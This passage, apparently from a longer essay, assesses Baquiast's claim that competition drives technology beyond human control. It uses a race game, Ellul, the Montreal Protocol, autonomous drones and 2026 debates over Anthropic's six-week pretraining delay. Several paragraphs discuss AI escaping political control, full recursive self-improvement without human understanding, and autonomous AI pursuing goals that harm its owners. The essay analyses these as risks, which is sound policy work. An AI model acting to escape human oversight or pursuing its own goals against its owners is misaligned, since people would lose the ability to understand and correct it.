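The asteroid example doesn't fit the argument, because competition between armies or companies does not cause asteroid impacts. Competition may even help, since states that build rockets out of rivalry can also use them against asteroids. In a test in September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. This suggests that people might be able to deflect a small asteroid if they saw it coming early enough.

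A better example appears in half a sentence in the pages on biology, where Baquiast expects researchers to develop new plants that can grow in regions made infertile by "the transformations under way" in natural environments. He does not consider stopping the transformations. One would expect this from the reconstructed argument, because a company can sell a plant that tolerates ruined soil, while it is much harder to make money by leaving the soil alone. But Baquiast does not make this connection, and he proposes no law, treaty or institution to deal with the cause.

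### Whether competition removes the power to stop

An invented game shows how competition could make knowledge useless. Two companies are developing a technology worth 100 in total, and each can race or go slowly. If they make the same choice, they split the 100 equally, but a company that races alone gets 90. A disaster would leave both with nothing. Its probability is 2% if both go slowly, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. Both companies know these figures. The table gives a company's average payoff.

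| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 49 | 8.5 |
| Company races | 76.5 | 40 |

Each company expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and expect 40 each, although each would expect 49 if both went slowly. Another study of the risks would not help, because the companies already know them. An agreement would help if each could check that the other was keeping it and punish a breach.

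The result depends on the numbers. If one company racing alone brought the probability of disaster above about 46%, a company that trusted its rival to go slowly would do better to go slowly too. So competition most easily leads companies to race despite knowing the danger when that danger is moderate compared with the prize. As the danger grows, the decision depends more on whether each company trusts the other to go slowly.

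Real rivals sometimes push each other into giving up control. Baquiast wrote in 2015 that military drones could already "in theory" identify targets alone and decide to destroy them. In the war in Ukraine, each side has jammed the radio link between the other's drones and their operators, and both have responded with drones that can keep following a target after the link fails. An army that insisted on human control up to the last second would lose more drones. A person usually still picks the target, so these drones do only part of what Baquiast described. But the pressure to give up control comes from the enemy, as his theory would predict.

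The response to ozone depletion is a counterexample. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Companies worldwide were competing to sell these gases, but governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production, and later agreed to end almost all of it. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, so they had little to gain by refusing to sign. Manufacturers also had substitutes to sell. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

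No single company could have protected the ozone layer by giving up sales, but governments acting together could. So the premise that knowledge gives nobody the power to stop is plausible for one competitor acting alone but false for all of them together. A defender of Baquiast could reply that ozone-depleting gases were a small part of the economy, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost everything people do. That is fair, but it makes the theory less general, because the theory would then have to predict which dangers people can stop. Substitutes and enforceable agreements would probably matter more to that prediction than competition would.

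### Ellul's autonomous technique

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and historian of law, had a more pessimistic theory. In *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) he used "technique" for every method people choose for its efficiency, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once somebody has calculated which method is the most efficient, the person who seems to choose has no real choice and only records the result. Each technique also creates problems that people solve with more technique. Ellul called technique autonomous, meaning that politics, economics and morality no longer directed it, not that machines act without people.

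Latouche (1998), in *La société moderne face au défi technologique*, describes Ellul's technical society as one where technique has turned from a means into an end. He illustrates this with an example from the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, in which somebody invents an electric razor to save time, spends the time saved on designing a faster razor, and so on.

In this story, the pursuit of efficiency keeps technique growing without a rival razor maker, so Ellul and Baquiast should disagree about what would happen if competition ended. Under a world government with a single razor factory, Ellul would expect technique to keep growing. Baquiast could explain such growth only by human drives and the demands of the technique itself. Limiting competition is therefore a possible remedy in Baquiast's theory but not in Ellul's. The Montreal Protocol seems to support Baquiast, although Ellul could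 answer that the chemical industry merely replaced one technique with another.

Latouche accepts neither picture entirely. He thinks technique is always tied to culture, the economy and politics, and he counts "the rejection of technical fate" among the main results of his approach. He also denies that technique has been the same throughout history. Older societies had tools but did not treat technique as a separate sphere with its own value. If Latouche is right, the loss of control is a feature of modern societies and cannot simply follow from a symbiosis that began with the australopithecines. Baquiast would need to explain what changed, and "competition" is a weak answer because ancient states competed too.

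### The people who carry it out

In *Ce que signifie « avoir les moyens »*, Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of radical critics of technology from Grenoble, makes an objection to Marx and Ellul that also applies to Baquiast. The group rejects the idea, which it attributes to Marx, Ellul and their followers, that capitalism and technique are automatic systems whose managers only carry out orders. It argues that a technique may have a logic of its own, but that this logic has no effect until people who have the means put it into practice against the will of others, who generally lose.

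On this account, capitalists are people with a passion for power. They accumulate whatever brings power in their time, whether cattle, land, weapons, money or machines. Saying that "the system" is responsible hides what they have done. The group is particularly critical of the defence that others will do it if we don't, which it calls the "Eichmann syndrome", after the Nazi official who organised deportations to the death camps.

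Baquiast can answer part of this well. He does not say that techniques act alone, and a passion for power can easily be one of his anthropological determinisms. He could also ask why these particular people have the means. If cautious owners tend to fall behind or sell their companies, the people still in charge after thirty years will mostly be those who did not hesitate, even though nobody selected them for it. The two accounts can then both be true, since Pièces et main d'œuvre describes what the people in charge want and Baquiast explains how people with such aims keep ending up in charge.

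The reply does not refute the point about responsibility. "Others will do it" is an excuse, but it is also a prediction that can be checked. It is correct in the invented game, where a company that goes slowly alone prevents very little. In other cases nobody else has the money or the skill to do it, so the person who makes the excuse causes the result. Baquiast writes that competition shapes the Earth, but he does not ask when a refusal would have changed anything.

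The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi are closer to Baquiast on one point. In *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025), they observe that the race for supremacy among the large AI companies confines these companies to a purely technical view of AI's future.

But they also warn against believing that AI's progress towards its original goal, a computer system with intelligence in the full sense, is irresistible. They mainly doubt whether the research will succeed, which doesn't imply that people could stop it if it were succeeding. In their history of the field, researchers gave up parts of the original goal, such as consciousness and emotions, because the task proved immense, not because the public or a government had asked them to.

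Andler and Khamassi wrote the chapter for a collective volume subtitled *Pour reprendre la main, la sagesse collective* (roughly "collective wisdom, to regain control"), and Andler is one of its two editors. They examine under what conditions people could build and deploy AI ethically, and whether these conditions hold today. There would be little point in asking this if nobody could act on the answer, so they seem to think people could regain control together but have not yet done so.

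### What Baquiast expected of AI

Baquiast presented his expectations of AI with different degrees of confidence. He stated as fact that some trading software makes its own decisions. He attributed the prediction of a humanoid robot with an artificial brain to "many specialists", who expected it between about 2035 and 2045, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

Baquiast wrote that researchers had already got swarms of robots to develop symbolic behaviour and social languages that no human had imposed on them. His boldest forecast was that such populations, "once authorised" to emancipate themselves, would develop forms of thought, perhaps even consciousness, and cultures as capable as human ones and probably more original. The condition is strange in a theory where nobody directs the outcome, because somebody has to give the authorisation.

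By 2026 the fastest progress had come from software rather than swarms of robots. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at these companies, although four years earlier they could hardly manage one sensible line. Baquiast was right that software would take over decisions from skilled people, but in the article he named finance, security and medicine and did not mention AI development.

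His expectation that these techniques might escape political control has held up fairly well. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They argued, much as Baquiast did, that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to set the pace for the whole field.

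They drew a different conclusion from it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools, which assumes that governments can still gain control. There had been some progress by the end of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) mentions a White House accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, and steps towards a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

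### Autonomous machines and the humans attached to them

Autonomous machines can still live in symbiosis with humans if "autonomous" means only that they can decide and act without a human deciding each step. An AI model can work on a program for hours on its own, but people choose its training data, pay for its electricity and use what it produces.

But the symbiosis is a weak reason to doubt that machines will surpass humans, because one partner can surpass the other. Horses and riders worked closely together for thousands of years, and the horses were always faster.

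Andler and Khamassi define autonomy more strictly, as the capacity to set one's own goals and to choose and order one's actions accordingly. They consider some degree of it necessary for general AI. A machine with its own goals might gain from something that harmed its owners, whereas the parts of an anthropotechnical system are supposed to prosper or suffer together.

The symbiosis could also end if machines began to develop without human participation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei on "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei says that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future. People would still live with the consequences. Baquiast treated the joint development of humans and technology as a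 permanent fact about the species since the first tools, but people may have to decide to preserve it.

### A training run delayed by six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, the head of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had itself slowed down, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision.

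He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it will make little difference. Using its model, the group estimates that it will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such rules. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days and a 60-day wait by about 126. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only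 slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The exact numbers deserve little trust, since they come from a single model of a process that has never happened, but even the longer delay is far less than a year.

Much of this fits Baquiast's theory. The head of one leading company believes that the danger is serious and that the field should slow down, but his company's delay is shorter than the usual gap between competitors. He regards a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Even Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement to slow down, would not hold to a pause in every case. If China refused to negotiate and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without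 losing.

The estimate of two to three days is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Lifland notes that Anthropic is continuing its research and development during the delay. The effect is therefore small at least partly because the company postponed only one training run, rather than because rivals took advantage of the delay. Anthropic could have stopped more of its work. It also chose a 14-day wait for itself while proposing that the law require 60 to 90 days for everyone.

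The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the choice was simply bad. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls his earlier image of a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading the new essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Like Pièces et main d'œuvre, he holds the driver responsible.

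Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and he wants to use competition to improve these choices. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "race to the top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Baquiast could accept this mechanism, since he wrote that competition shapes the Earth for better as well as for worse. But Amodei admits that the mechanism works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

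Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and one morning's trading doesn't show whether a company can safely fall behind. The behaviour of Anthropic's competitors will be more informative. If they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic and it then shortens its next delay, that will support Baquiast's view of competition. If they adopt similar delays, Amodei will have the better case.
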